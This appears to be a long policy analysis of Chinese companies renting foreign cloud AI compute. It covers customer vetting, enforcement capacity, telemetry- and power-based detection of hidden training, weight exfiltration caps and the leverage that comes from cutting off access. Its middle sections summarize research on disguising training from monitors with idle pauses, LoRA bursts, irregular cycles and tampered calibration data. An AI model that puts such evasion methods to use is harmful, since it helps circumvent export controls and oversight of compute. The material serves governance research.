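Egan and Heim expected the work of checking customers to fall on a few large American companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have big compliance departments. Many of the known rentals to Chinese companies have since gone through smaller foreign operators, such as Datasection and Aolani, which have fewer people to check customers and may depend much more on each contract.

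In the fall of 2026, Nvidia introduced its own check, the 51% quota for non-Chinese business, which the Financial Times reported on November 3. The condition applies only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales teams passed it on verbally, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

The condition limits how far an operator can specialize in Chinese customers, but it still allows very large rentals. If the share refers to chips, an operator with 100,000 of them could rent 49,000 to Chinese companies, almost 20 times as many as Kimi K3's final run needed. The condition also doesn't exclude military customers, who could be part of the permitted 49%.

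The condition also gives operators a reason not to look closely at who their customers are. Previously, an operator lost nothing by recording a customer as Chinese. Now, if an operator is close to the limit, discovering that a Singapore customer has a parent company in Beijing could put its chip supply at risk. Because the instruction was verbal, an outside auditor also has no written definition of a Chinese customer to apply. The November rule gives operators a similar reason not to look, but its "knowledge" test and legal penalties make deliberate ignorance risky.

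The incentives for screening customers are worst when the chip buyer is Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened H200 sales to China, makes the buyer responsible for screening remote users. A company like Tencent would therefore be screening Chinese customers on behalf of the US government, possibly against the Chinese government's wishes. When customers rent from a foreign operator, at least the first check is done by a company outside China.

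### The limits of BIS

Tan writes that BIS is already "stretched thin" by its work on hardware exports, citing assessments by the Government Accountability Office, the auditing agency of the US Congress. BIS cannot examine every customer of every foreign data center, so operators will have to do most of the vetting.

Banking works in much the same way. Egan and Heim report that American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with rules against financial crime in 2022. FinCEN, the Treasury agency that enforces the reporting rules, had a budget of $229 million and 350 staff in 2024. The institutions' spending was nearly 180 times the agency's budget. The government has to supply a believable threat of punishment. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements and few banks complied. Then the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000, and reporting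 rose sharply across the industry.

BIS could have a similar effect by punishing one or two operators, but the Megaspeed case suggests that this is slow, since seventeen months passed between the inspection and the listing. According to Faisal, the listing was the first addition to the Entity List since October 2025. Staffing may not be the main reason for the pause in additions. Washington and Beijing agreed to a truce on trade restrictions in the fall of 2025, and the U.S. government may have held back to preserve it.

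BIS's licensing workload is about to grow. The agency expected its January policy on H200 sales to bring in about 100 more license applications a year. The November rule will probably bring many more, especially because it requires licenses for five more countries. Reviewing applications for single, harmless servers leaves officials less time to examine one that conceals a large Chinese customer.

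Banks also have international support. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards and names countries that fail to apply them, and 166 national financial intelligence units share information through a network called the Egmont Group. Nothing comparable exists for compute, so a customer rejected by cloud operators in one country can try operators in another.

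### Whether checks drive customers to Chinese clouds

Checks also burden honest customers and operators. Tan reports the concern that vetting would raise costs and reduce revenue for foreign data centers, which might then replace American chips with more convenient Chinese ones. Customers who dislike disclosing details about their owners might also move to a Chinese cloud company. The United States would lose business and influence, and could no longer see any of the compute those customers used.

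For now, customers have few alternatives to move to. Tan notes that Chinese providers have a severe shortage of AI chips for export. An honest customer with a large order also has little to fear from a check, since it has already given its bank most of the same information. If the scheme applies only above a high threshold, it would not affect a startup renting eight chips.

That reply is weaker over a longer period. Tan expects the market for data center space in Southeast Asia to grow 42% faster than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years. China's chip shortage may ease in that time, and a region that had built its data centers around Chinese chips might adopt Chinese technical standards. Host governments may also object, because American rules would decide whom companies in their countries can serve. Tan suggests limiting the burden by applying the strictest checks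 to organizations on the Entity List and their affiliates, and auditing other customers only when they rent more than a set amount of compute.

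## Whether a provider can see and stop misuse

Even if an operator has confirmed that its customer is Alibaba, it must still find out what Alibaba does with the chips and step in before any harm occurs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of the November 2026 rule lists these dangers: weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and sabotage, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. An operator could interrupt some of this misuse but would never notice the rest, because the harmful step may not take place in its data center.

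### Four kinds of misuse

**Running military or surveillance work.** An intelligence agency might use rented chips to search satellite images, or a police force might use them to match faces in camera footage. The work runs on the provider's machines throughout, so the provider can stop it by ending the rental. This gives the provider more control than in the other three cases, but only if it recognizes the work. That is hard because software that finds missile launchers in satellite images uses the chips in much the same way as software that finds swimming pools.

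**Cyberattacks.** A customer could run a model that looks for flaws in other people's software and writes code to exploit them. If the attack comes directly from the data center, victims may complain to the operator, who can close the account. A careful attacker would avoid this by sending the model's output to its own computers and attacking from there. Closing the account stops only the current campaign, because the attacker can run the same model on a few servers elsewhere.

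**Training a specialized weapons-related model.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the full text of the AI Diffusion Rule, gives the example of a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could give non-experts instructions and troubleshooting help for making weapons. Training such a model may not take much compute. President Biden's order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences once training had used 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. A hundred H100s running at 35% of their peak speed would reach that lower threshold in about 33 days, and the November rule requires no license for so few chips. Ending the rental helps only if the operator does it before training is finished.

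A company trains a general model for ordinary customers, and the military later uses a copy for planning or intelligence analysis. Nothing improper happens in the data center, so the operator has no misuse to detect. The operator could prevent this use only by refusing to host the training or by keeping the finished model from leaving the data center. CSET assumed in 2023 that the risk of such diversion was high, because China has a policy of sharing advanced technology between its companies and its armed forces.

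### What an operator sees without reading customer data

The idea that operators could monitor their customers' work is older than the dispute over Chinese rentals. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed that operators help enforce AI regulation in general, much as banks help enforce the laws against money laundering. They argued that an operator can tell what kind of work a job is and how much compute it uses without reading the customer's data. Operators already have most of the information they need to do this.

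| Information | Does the operator have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably by working more slowly |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some operators do | Partly, probably by working more slowly |
| Code, data and model weights | Not normally | Yes, by encrypting them |

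A training run the size of Kimi K3's would be easy to notice. Its roughly 2,500 Blackwell chips would draw about 5 megawatts, including cooling, almost continuously for two or three months. They would exchange a lot of data with one another and relatively little with the outside world. If a cluster of the same size served a chatbot instead, its activity would rise and fall with its users' daily routines, and it would constantly send out answers.

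An operator can estimate the scale of a customer's work from the bill alone. If a customer rents 2,500 GB200s for 75 days and runs them at 35% of their peak 8-bit speed, it can perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is the most any single model could have used, since the customer may have divided the time among several. Heim and colleagues call this method compute accounting. They note that a customer can evade it by training a model partway with one operator and finishing it with another, so that neither sees the full total. They therefore recommend that operators record how fast a customer uses compute as well as how much. By that measure, a customer that rents 2,500 chips for only two weeks would still attract attention.

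### What it could see if it looked

In an ordinary rental, the customer's code and data are readable in the machine's memory while the chips work on them, so the operator, which owns the machine, could in principle read them. By custom and contract, it does so only to keep the service running or when the law compels it. According to Tan, cloud companies generally say they do not monitor customers' work, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical ability.

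American law gives providers another reason not to monitor their customers. A provider breaks the rules against supporting Chinese military intelligence only if it knows what it is supporting, and inspecting customers' work may give it that knowledge. Unless the government requires monitoring, a cautious lawyer might well advise against it.

Even if a customer encrypts its files in storage and on their way to the data center, the operator may still be able to read them during training, because the machine has to decrypt the data before the chips can use it. Confidential computing prevents this. The processor keeps the customer's code and data in a protected area, and the hardware blocks access by everyone else, including the operator's own administrators. Nvidia's H100 and recent data center processors from Intel and AMD have this feature.

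A customer that uses confidential computing can hide its code, data and weights from the operator, but the operator can still measure the number of chips, the hours of use, the power draw and the volume of traffic. The operator would lose its best chance of recognizing military image analysis or a weapons-related model, since both look like ordinary work by those measures.

The same hardware could also help with oversight. A protected processor can issue a signed statement about the software it is running, so a customer might prove that its model had passed a safety test, or had been trained without certain data, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. One proposed method for checking training data still required the customer to show sensitive data to the checker. Even if a customer truthfully reports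 how it trained a model, the armed forces could still use the model afterward.

### Telling training from inference

BIS could license rentals to Chinese companies on the condition that they only run finished models. Operators would then need to detect training. Heim and colleagues thought this was probably feasible for very large jobs, and they cited a classifier that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a few standard setups, and even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

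Training is recognizable because it involves steps that inference lacks. Inference passes data forward through the model once. In training, the chips then work backward through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and update the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. When many chips train one model, they also have to stop regularly to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls together.

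In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether an operator could detect training from readings that Nvidia's chips already provide. They recorded nine of these readings, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy. It mistook about 3% of other work for training, so an operator running 10,000 non-training jobs would have about 300 false alarms to investigate.

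They then spent five rounds trying to fool the classifier and retraining it on each new trick. The tricks included idle pauses, training mixed with inference, and imitations of cryptocurrency mining. In the last round, the attacker could study the classifier's inner workings, and the retrained classifier caught only 43% to 87% of that round's tricks that it had not yet seen. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of attempts to hide training spread over several chips. This is encouraging for monitoring large clusters, although the experiments used at most eight chips at a time.

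The study assumes that a cloud customer doesn't control the machine's basic software. A customer that rents whole bare servers, as large developers often do, may control it and could report false readings. The operator would then need measurements the customer can't alter, such as readings from power meters on the racks.

A government that distrusts the operator, as the United States distrusts Megaspeed, also needs outside measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

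The hardest disguise to detect was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute way to adjust an existing model by training a small set of added weights. When the researchers scattered short bursts of LoRA among ordinary inference, a classifier not trained on this disguise detected it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a test for the brief dip in power during each update raised the detection rate to at least 98%. All four of the researchers' disguises slowed training, with speed falling by 28% to 69%.

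LoRA adapts a model that someone has already trained, so it wouldn't help a company hide the training of a new model like Kimi. But it would suit someone who wanted to turn a freely available model into an assistant for weapons work. Monitoring is therefore least reliable for the small, specialized jobs that also fall below the licensing threshold.

### Checking against declared work

A different approach is to learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The detector was fitted only to idling and inference, then tested on short episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference. It caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

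The method would need changes before anyone could use it on a large cluster. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 2,500 chips would produce about 280 an hour. An inspector could ignore alarms unless many chips raised them together, but nobody has tested this rule. The experiment also used a tiny model, with 168 million weights.

The approach is also vulnerable to an operator that cheats while the inspector records the permitted work. In one test, Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the detector's sensitivity. The detector then missed every instance of one kind of hidden training. It raised no more false alarms than before and still flagged undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an obvious example would have concluded that it worked.

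Putting one meter on a whole building would be much simpler. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of synchronized training, roughly one cycle per second, in a facility's total power draw. In real training, this frequency drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so their method tracks the changes. Using five minutes of data from a meter that takes only two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

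The best disguise they found was to drastically vary the amount of work in each cycle. It hid the training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale trials, a model trained with irregular cycles also needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same quality. Kimi K3's final training run would cost about $13.5 million in rented compute. If the penalty were similar for a model like it, hiding the run would raise the cost to between $26 million and $50 million, which a large company or a government could afford.

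These detection rates come from a simulation in which a single training run used 90% of the site's AI power. In a building that many customers share, the rhythm of one customer's power use would be harder to pick out, and other machinery with a similar cycle could trigger a false alarm.

### What monitoring cannot settle

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of monitoring proposals, warns that training and inference may become harder for a monitor to tell apart, and that regulators have no complete framework for inference. Developers already train models by having them attempt many problems and then adjusting the weights based on the results. Most of the computation in this process can be inference.

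Telling one kind of inference from another is even harder, which matters because the November rule exempts recommender systems. Rahman and Tajdari describe an earlier system, WAVE, that identifies types of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy. Its detailed measurements make the workload run 13 to 54 times slower, so no operator could run it continuously. A spot check lasting a few minutes might be tolerable, but a customer that knew when to expect one could switch to ranking videos during the check.

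Even perfect recognition of a job would not reveal its purpose. A general model needs the same chips, power and training whether it will serve Alibaba's shoppers or a military planner. An operator can stop the training if the license forbids it, but otherwise has no signal that it should intervene.

### The finished model is a file

The strongest argument against relying on remote access to prevent misuse is that training produces a file of model weights, which the operator can't recall once the customer has copied it out.

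A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second line, a modest connection for a data center, takes a little over 13 minutes. Training the model takes months, but an operator that discovers the misuse only on the last day has almost no time to stop the customer from copying the model out.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license to send the weights of the most advanced models to any country, but only if the developer kept the weights private. A developer could therefore have avoided the requirement by publishing the weights, and any army could then have downloaded them. The November 2026 rule abolished the requirement.

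An operator could instead limit how much data leaves the building. If a customer could send out only one gigabyte a day, the same one-terabyte file would take 1,000 days, or nearly three years. By then the model would be badly out of date. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights at one byte each, would take more than seven years. The operator would only have to count bytes, so the limit would work even if the customer encrypted everything.

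The customer has several ways to shrink what it sends, however.

- It can store each weight in 4 bits instead of 8, usually at a small cost in quality, which halves the time to 500 days.
- If it started from a published model, it needs to send only the changes. A LoRA adjustment a thousandth the size of the trillion-weight model would fit into a single day's allowance.
- It can send answers instead of weights and use them to train another model at home. At 4 kilobytes each, the 16 million answers that Anthropic accused Chinese developers of collecting come to 64 gigabytes, or about two months under the cap.

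A copy trained on a model's answers is usually weaker than the original, and the customer would need its own chips to train it. The cap on outgoing data would therefore protect a large new model fairly well, but it would do little to stop a customer from taking out a small adjustment to an old one. The cap would also have to cover disks carried out of the building.

### Whether a customer would accept a cap

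Few developers would train their main model under such a cap. The only complete copy would sit in a foreign company's building, where the operator could lock them out and a government could seize it. Moonshot and Alibaba also publish many of their models' weights to attract users, which the cap would prevent. Developers would go elsewhere as long as any operator offered comparable chips without the cap.

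The cap would also interfere with ordinary business. At 2 kilobytes per answer, one gigabyte a day covers 500,000 answers, which is too few for a popular chatbot. A service that generates video would reach the cap much sooner. An operator could raise the cap for such customers, but a service that legitimately sends out a terabyte a day could also send out a model's weights within days, and encryption would make them look like any other traffic.

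A customer running a modest amount of inference could tolerate the cap more easily. It already has a copy of its model outside the cloud, so it loses nothing by being unable to export it, and it may need only text answers. But this customer could also use a finished model through an interface, and it was never likely to export a valuable new model.

BIS could reduce the competition from more lenient operators by making a cap a condition of every license. That would bind established operators in Malaysia and Japan, though not those in the United States, where the rule requires no license. Chinese developers would then compare a capped rental with Huawei's chips, smuggled Nvidia chips and small rentals below the threshold. Some might accept the cap if they were short enough of compute, but this is a guess, because no operator is publicly known to have offered such terms.

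### Military uses that need chips on site

Renting does rule out some military uses. Tan names autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions as uses that still require physical access to chips. A drone that depends on a data center in Johor is useless once an enemy jams its radio link. An air defense system can't wait for an answer from abroad, and the military using it can't count on a foreign operator to keep supplying it during a war.

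In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed the military uses that worried it: decision making, planning, logistics, and autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence, electronic warfare and jamming. Radar and jamming need processors close to the antennas. Planning and logistics can use a distant data center in peacetime, and Tan considers the cloud more than sufficient for intelligence analysis and for training frontier models.

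Denying chips on site has limited benefit because running a trained model takes few of them. A trillion-weight model at one byte per weight fits into the memory of 13 H100s, which in practice means two servers of eight, so a command post could run a copy on a single rack. China makes its own AI chips, and smugglers have brought in hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. A ban on sales makes it more expensive for China's armed forces to run such models on a large scale, but it can't keep them from running a few copies of a model that a civilian company trained abroad.

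Most weapons also can't carry a data center chip that draws around 1,000 watts. They use smaller processors, which the main controls on AI chips largely don't cover. For these weapons, rented compute matters more for training the software, which engineers later compress to fit on board.

### Watching a rival's work

Even if an operator can't stop a customer from developing a general model, its government might learn about the work. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect intelligence from American cloud companies about foreigners outside the United States. A Chinese developer that rents chips from one of these companies could therefore expose its work to US agencies. If it bought chips and ran them in China instead, the agencies would need another way to collect that intelligence.

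A cloud provider could estimate the scale of a customer's training run from billing records alone. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on rented chips, which nobody has established, its provider could have done this weeks or months before the release surprised Washington. These records are also hard to fake, because a customer that wants to simulate a large training run has to pay for one. Access to the machines' memory would reveal much more, including training methods, failed experiments and models that the developer never publishes.

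Chinese companies know this, so Tan expects them to prefer renting in third countries. An operator such as Indosat is not an American cloud company, so US agencies would need Indonesia's cooperation or a covert source. A developer that rents in the United States can use confidential computing and keep its most sensitive experiments in China. The agencies would then learn how much it was training but little about its methods.

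The November rule could bring more of this work into American data centers. Tan predicted in May that Chinese companies would consider moving there if Washington restricted only foreign data centers, as the rule does. Using foreign data centers now carries more legal risk, but the risk of surveillance in American ones is no lower than before, so whether the companies move depends on how badly they need the chips.

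Intelligence collection could also harm the cloud business. The law that Tan describes covers foreigners generally, so a German carmaker has some of the same reasons to worry as a Chinese developer. If customers believed that American operators routinely passed their work to intelligence agencies, some would rent elsewhere. This is one reason for operators to keep promising that they don't look at customers' work.

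Surveillance can deter misuse even if it never detects any. A Chinese military institute that assumes US agencies can read everything on an American company's servers will hesitate to put its work there. To deter misuse, the US government would want its access to be well known, whereas an agency hoping to learn secrets would prefer that customers forget about it. A civilian developer has less to hide and may rent the chips anyway. American agencies would then mostly see general-purpose models being trained, and would have no legal means of keeping the weights from going to China.

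## What gives the provider leverage

A cloud operator that can't recognize misuse can still end the rental, and RAND treats that power as a source of leverage over China. Economists and political scientists have studied threats to cut off trade since the 1940s, and their work suggests that the ability to cut off access gives leverage only under conditions that are hard to meet.

### Leverage, denial and shared interests

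Leverage is the ability to change another party's conduct by threatening to withhold something whose loss would hurt that party. It requires both a threat and a demand. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) defines economic coercion as a state's threat or act to disrupt exchange with another state unless that state gives in to "an articulated political demand". For example, Washington would be trying to use leverage if it told Beijing that Chinese companies would lose access to their rented chips unless China resumed certain mineral exports.

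Denial means weakening a rival, and it can succeed even if the rival doesn't change its conduct. The November 2026 rule, which is meant to hinder Chinese training of advanced models, is closer to denial, since it includes no step China could take to have the license requirement removed. Influence through shared interests needs no threat. ByteDance earns money from services that run on rented chips, so it has a reason to argue in Beijing for stable relations with the United States.

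A provider must supply a rival with compute before it can threaten to withdraw it, which conflicts with the goal of denying the rival compute. Until the provider makes that threat, the compute makes the rival stronger. Anyone who defends renting as a source of leverage has to show that the leverage outweighs that help.

### Three accounts of economic power

The economist Albert O. Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) distinguishes two ways that trade makes a state powerful. The first is the "supply effect", which an article on interest.co.nz describes as a state using trade to stockpile resources and moving its purchases toward reliable partners. The second is the "influence effect", which comes from the power to interrupt trade that another state needs.

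Trade gives one country influence over another when the other depends on it more. In the 1930s Nazi Germany deliberately made its smaller eastern neighbors dependent on trade with it. Germany bought a large share of each neighbor's exports but got only a small share of its own imports from each, so ending the trade would hurt the neighbor far more than Germany. Hirschman thought this influence grew with three things: how much the weaker country gained from the trade, how long and painful adjusting to its loss would be, and how powerful the businesses that depended on it were.

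A large economy does not guarantee such influence. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports on a test of Hirschman's predictions with modern data by the economists David Yang and Ernest Liu. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than expected for the size of its economy. Their measure covers trade in general, though, so the finding may not apply to advanced computing, where the United States is strong.

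*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at networks instead of pairs of countries. Its main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did by 2016. Each new member made SWIFT more useful to the others and harder to leave. A state can read what passes through such a hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect") if it has jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, which is based near Brussels, as long as they agreed. With the internet, the United States could collect information on its own, but it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off.

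Chip rentals in Virginia data centers resemble the internet case. American surveillance law lets the government collect information from the operator, but export law doesn't let BIS stop the rental. Rentals in Malaysia or Japan are more like SWIFT, because the US government may need the host country's help.

The comparison with SWIFT is limited because a data center isn't the same kind of hub. A bank joins SWIFT because other banks use it, but Tencent gains nothing when ByteDance rents from the same operator. Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary markets with many suppliers from their theory. The closer match to a hub is the supply of new chips, which Nvidia and TSMC dominate. The US government's power over foreign operators therefore comes mainly from their need for new chips.

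Drezner asks why some targets give in and others don't. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, UN sanctions cost Iraq about half of its prewar national product, but it surrendered no territory until it faced military force. Around the same time, the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, a friendly state. This pressure was much milder, but in 1992 a new Israeli government agreed to stop building new settlements in the occupied territories.

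Drezner argues that when a state expects many more disputes with the sender, conceding loses it the matter at hand and also leaves it with a weaker position and a reputation for yielding in the next dispute. Senders are therefore more tempted to coerce adversaries than allies, but adversaries concede less. Even when a cut-off would hurt the target far more than the sender, Drezner expects only moderate concessions from an adversary, compared with significant ones from an ally. When the difference in harm is small, he expects an adversary to concede little and a sender not to bother threatening an ally. China and the United States expect to be in conflict for decades, so under this theory RAND's proposal could win moderate concessions at most.

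### The conditions for a threat to work

A simple inequality brings these ideas together. Suppose a cut-off would cost the target L and giving in would cost it C, including the harm to its position in later disputes. The target believes that the chance of a cut-off is *p* if it refuses and *q* if it gives in. It gains by conceding only if

(*p* − *q*) × L > C.

If L is 100, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.1, the target will accept any demand that would make it lose less than 70. If it comes to believe that the provider will probably cut it off anyway, and *q* rises to 0.6, it will accept only demands that would make it lose less than 20, even though the threat is just as severe and believable as before.

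To have leverage, the provider therefore needs a rival that rents a large share of its compute and would be slow to replace what it lost, or *L* will be small. Cutting the rival off must do the provider little harm, and the threat must be believable, or *p* will be low. The rival must also believe that it will keep or regain access if it complies, or *q* will be high.

### The same million chips, rented or sold

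Suppose, using round numbers close to ChinaTalk's central estimate, that Chinese companies own 1.7 million H100-equivalents and rent another million. Cutting off all rentals would remove 37% of their compute at once. If the United States had instead sold them that million, ending sales would remove nothing immediately. The chips would drop out gradually as they failed or became too old to be worth running. If they last four to five years and their ages are evenly spread, a fifth to a quarter of the million would disappear each year.

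| Time since the provider acts | Loss if the million was rented | Loss if the million was sold |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 37% of all compute | None |
| One year | 37% | 7% to 9% |
| Two years | 37% | 15% to 19% |
| Four years | 37% | 30% to 37% |

The table excludes anything China adds in the meantime. The renter loses four to five times as many chip-hours as the owner over the first two years, but only about twice as many over four years. Renting therefore lets the provider inflict losses sooner, more than it increases their total, and speed matters most in a crisis that lasts weeks or months. If the sold chips were all new, the owner would lose even less in the early years than the table shows.

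If China lost 37% of its compute, it would lose less than 37% of the compute's value, because companies would give up their least valuable work first. ChinaTalk estimates that about 900,000 H100-equivalents of foreign chips are inside China, bought legally or smuggled. Developers could move their most important training to those chips. A final training run like Kimi K3's would use less than half a percent of the remaining 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The cut-off would mostly hurt experiments, new services and growth.

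It would also hurt some companies far more than others. If Oracle's cluster in Johor reached its projected size, ByteDance would account for about 70% of the rented million. Washington would then have considerable leverage over ByteDance, but leverage over Beijing only to the extent that Beijing cares about ByteDance's losses.

Still, compute is scarce enough in China that any large loss would hurt. In a 2026 Hudson Institute text, David Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described their limited access to compute. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) counters that reported rentals are too marginal to show real dependence on American chips. That is hard to accept if rentals make up a third of the total, but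 Brookings may be right that China's armed forces could manage with domestic chips.

### How long China would need to replace the loss

Huawei is the most important domestic source of replacements. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect it to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Its main chip this year, the Ascend 950, has half the computing power of an H100, so that is about 750,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much. Feith cites a much lower estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. That is about 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, counting each B300 as 2.5 H100s.

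Output will grow, though. Somala and Bye think Huawei will stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Huawei is now behind by a factor of 25, so to stay four years behind, it would have to grow roughly as fast as Nvidia did over the last four years, or about 2.2-fold a year. The table applies this rate to all three figures and assumes a complete cut-off at the start of 2027.

| Huawei's output in 2026 (H100-equivalents) | Time to replace a million if output stays flat | If output grows 2.2-fold a year | With growth, but only a third of output available |
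|---|---|---|---|
| 750,000 (Somala and Bye) | 16 months | 7 months | 16 months |
| 400,000 (Institute for Progress, high) | 2.5 years | 13 months | 2 years |
| 155,000 (Institute for Progress, low) | 6.5 years | 22 months | 3 years |

The last column is the most realistic, because most of Huawei's output already has buyers who want it for expansion. In *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026), Peddie reports that the company has moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months but admits that it can't meet demand. Other Chinese chipmakers would shorten the wait, as would smugglers, who may have brought in more than half a million H100-equivalents in 2026 alone. A reasonable guess is therefore that China would need one to three years to replace the quantity of compute it lost. During that time it would still fall behind its previous path, since chips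 that replace lost compute can't also add to the total.

Electricity is unlikely to hold China back. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists how many 16-bit operations various chips perform per joule: about 1,100 billion for Huawei's Ascend 910C, about 1,400 billion for Nvidia's H100 and 2,250 billion for Nvidia's B200. At those rates, B200s with the computing power of a million H100s would draw about 440 megawatts, and equivalent 910Cs would draw roughly 900. The difference is about the output of one mid-sized power station, and China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, according to Brookings.

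Software and manufacturing are harder problems. Blablová and Rahman report that developers find Huawei's programming software, CANN, unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei sends engineers to help large customers move their code from Nvidia's CUDA. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, reportedly got fewer than half of them to work, while TSMC got 90% at the same level of technology. Many Chinese developers therefore run finished models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek has gone further and optimized its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips.

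This division of labor makes a cut-off less harmful than you would expect from the totals. If a company lost its rented Nvidia chips, it could move more inference to Huawei's chips and use its own Nvidia chips for training. It could do this even before Huawei had a chip that does everything a B200 does.

### What a cut-off would cost the provider

The lost rent would be small relative to the American economy. A million H100-equivalents is about 400,000 Blackwells. At the $80,000 per chip that Tencent agreed to pay in Japan, the contracts would be worth $32 billion, or $6.4 billion a year if they ran for five years. Nvidia's weekly revenue is more than $6.4 billion. While AI chips are scarce, operators could rent most of the capacity to other customers, though perhaps at a lower price. They would lose much more if there were a glut of chips.

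By this measure alone, the difference in costs is large and favors the provider. Drezner expects an adversary to make moderate concessions in this situation. But China could impose further costs by retaliating.

### Whether China would believe the threat and the promise

The United States has shown through the H20 ban and the November rule that it is willing to restrict computing power, so Beijing has reason to take a new threat seriously. But Beijing has also seen Washington retreat on the H20 and, under pressure over rare earths, on a wider export rule.

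The provider's promise not to punish a customer that complies is weaker than its threat to punish one that doesn't. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a state trying to coerce another must persuade it that it will punish defiance and won't punish compliance. Pauly (2024) shows in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* that such assurances were important in the bargaining over Iran's nuclear program, and finds that even severe and credible threats can fail without them.

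Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* explains that a state's strength makes its threats more believable but also gives its target more reason to fear being harmed even after complying. Cloud providers face the same problem, because an operator that can switch off a cluster in seconds can do so again the day after the customer makes a concession.

American policy toward China's AI industry has given Beijing specific reasons for doubt. After the Commerce Department reversed its ban on the H20, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip, and Nvidia stopped making it. According to Brookings, Beijing concluded that Washington would keep changing the rules, and would take away the H200 too if Chinese companies learned to build competitive models with it. The cut-off would then depend on how good Chinese AI was, and China could not prevent it by making concessions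 on other subjects. The stated purpose of the November rule supports that fear.

One advantage of renting chips over selling them is that an operator can restore access within hours, or in steps as the other side carries out its part of a deal, and the customer can see at once whether the chips are working. But if the operator has since rented the chips to someone else, the government may have no capacity to give back. To make a believable promise to restore access, the government would have to hold the chips in reserve, which would make the threat more expensive.

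### Whether the lever works only once

Tan reports the argument that Washington should wait because it can restrict rentals only once. That argument is sound for a complete and permanent cut-off, since a customer that has lost a third of its compute overnight will not rent that much from the same source again.

However, a threat can work without being carried out. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they begin. Most successful coercion should therefore end at the threat, and studies that look only at sanctions in force will underestimate how effective coercion is. A provider could threaten several times, or suspend one contract for a month, without using up all its leverage. Tan similarly argues that the Remote Access Security Act could help Washington win concessions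 even if BIS never issued a rule under it.

But even a threat that is never carried out alerts the customer to the danger, and the customer can prepare. The H20 episode suggests that even a reversed ban can drive a government away from a supplier. Repeated threats would work best if they were small and came with demands that China could easily meet.

Waiting to use this leverage also has a downside. Suppose Chinese companies keep renting a million H100-equivalents while the 1.7 million they own doubles every year. The rented share of their total would fall from 37% to 23% after one year and 13% after two. The provider keeps the same leverage only if rentals grow as fast as China's own stock, and in that case it helps its rival more each year.

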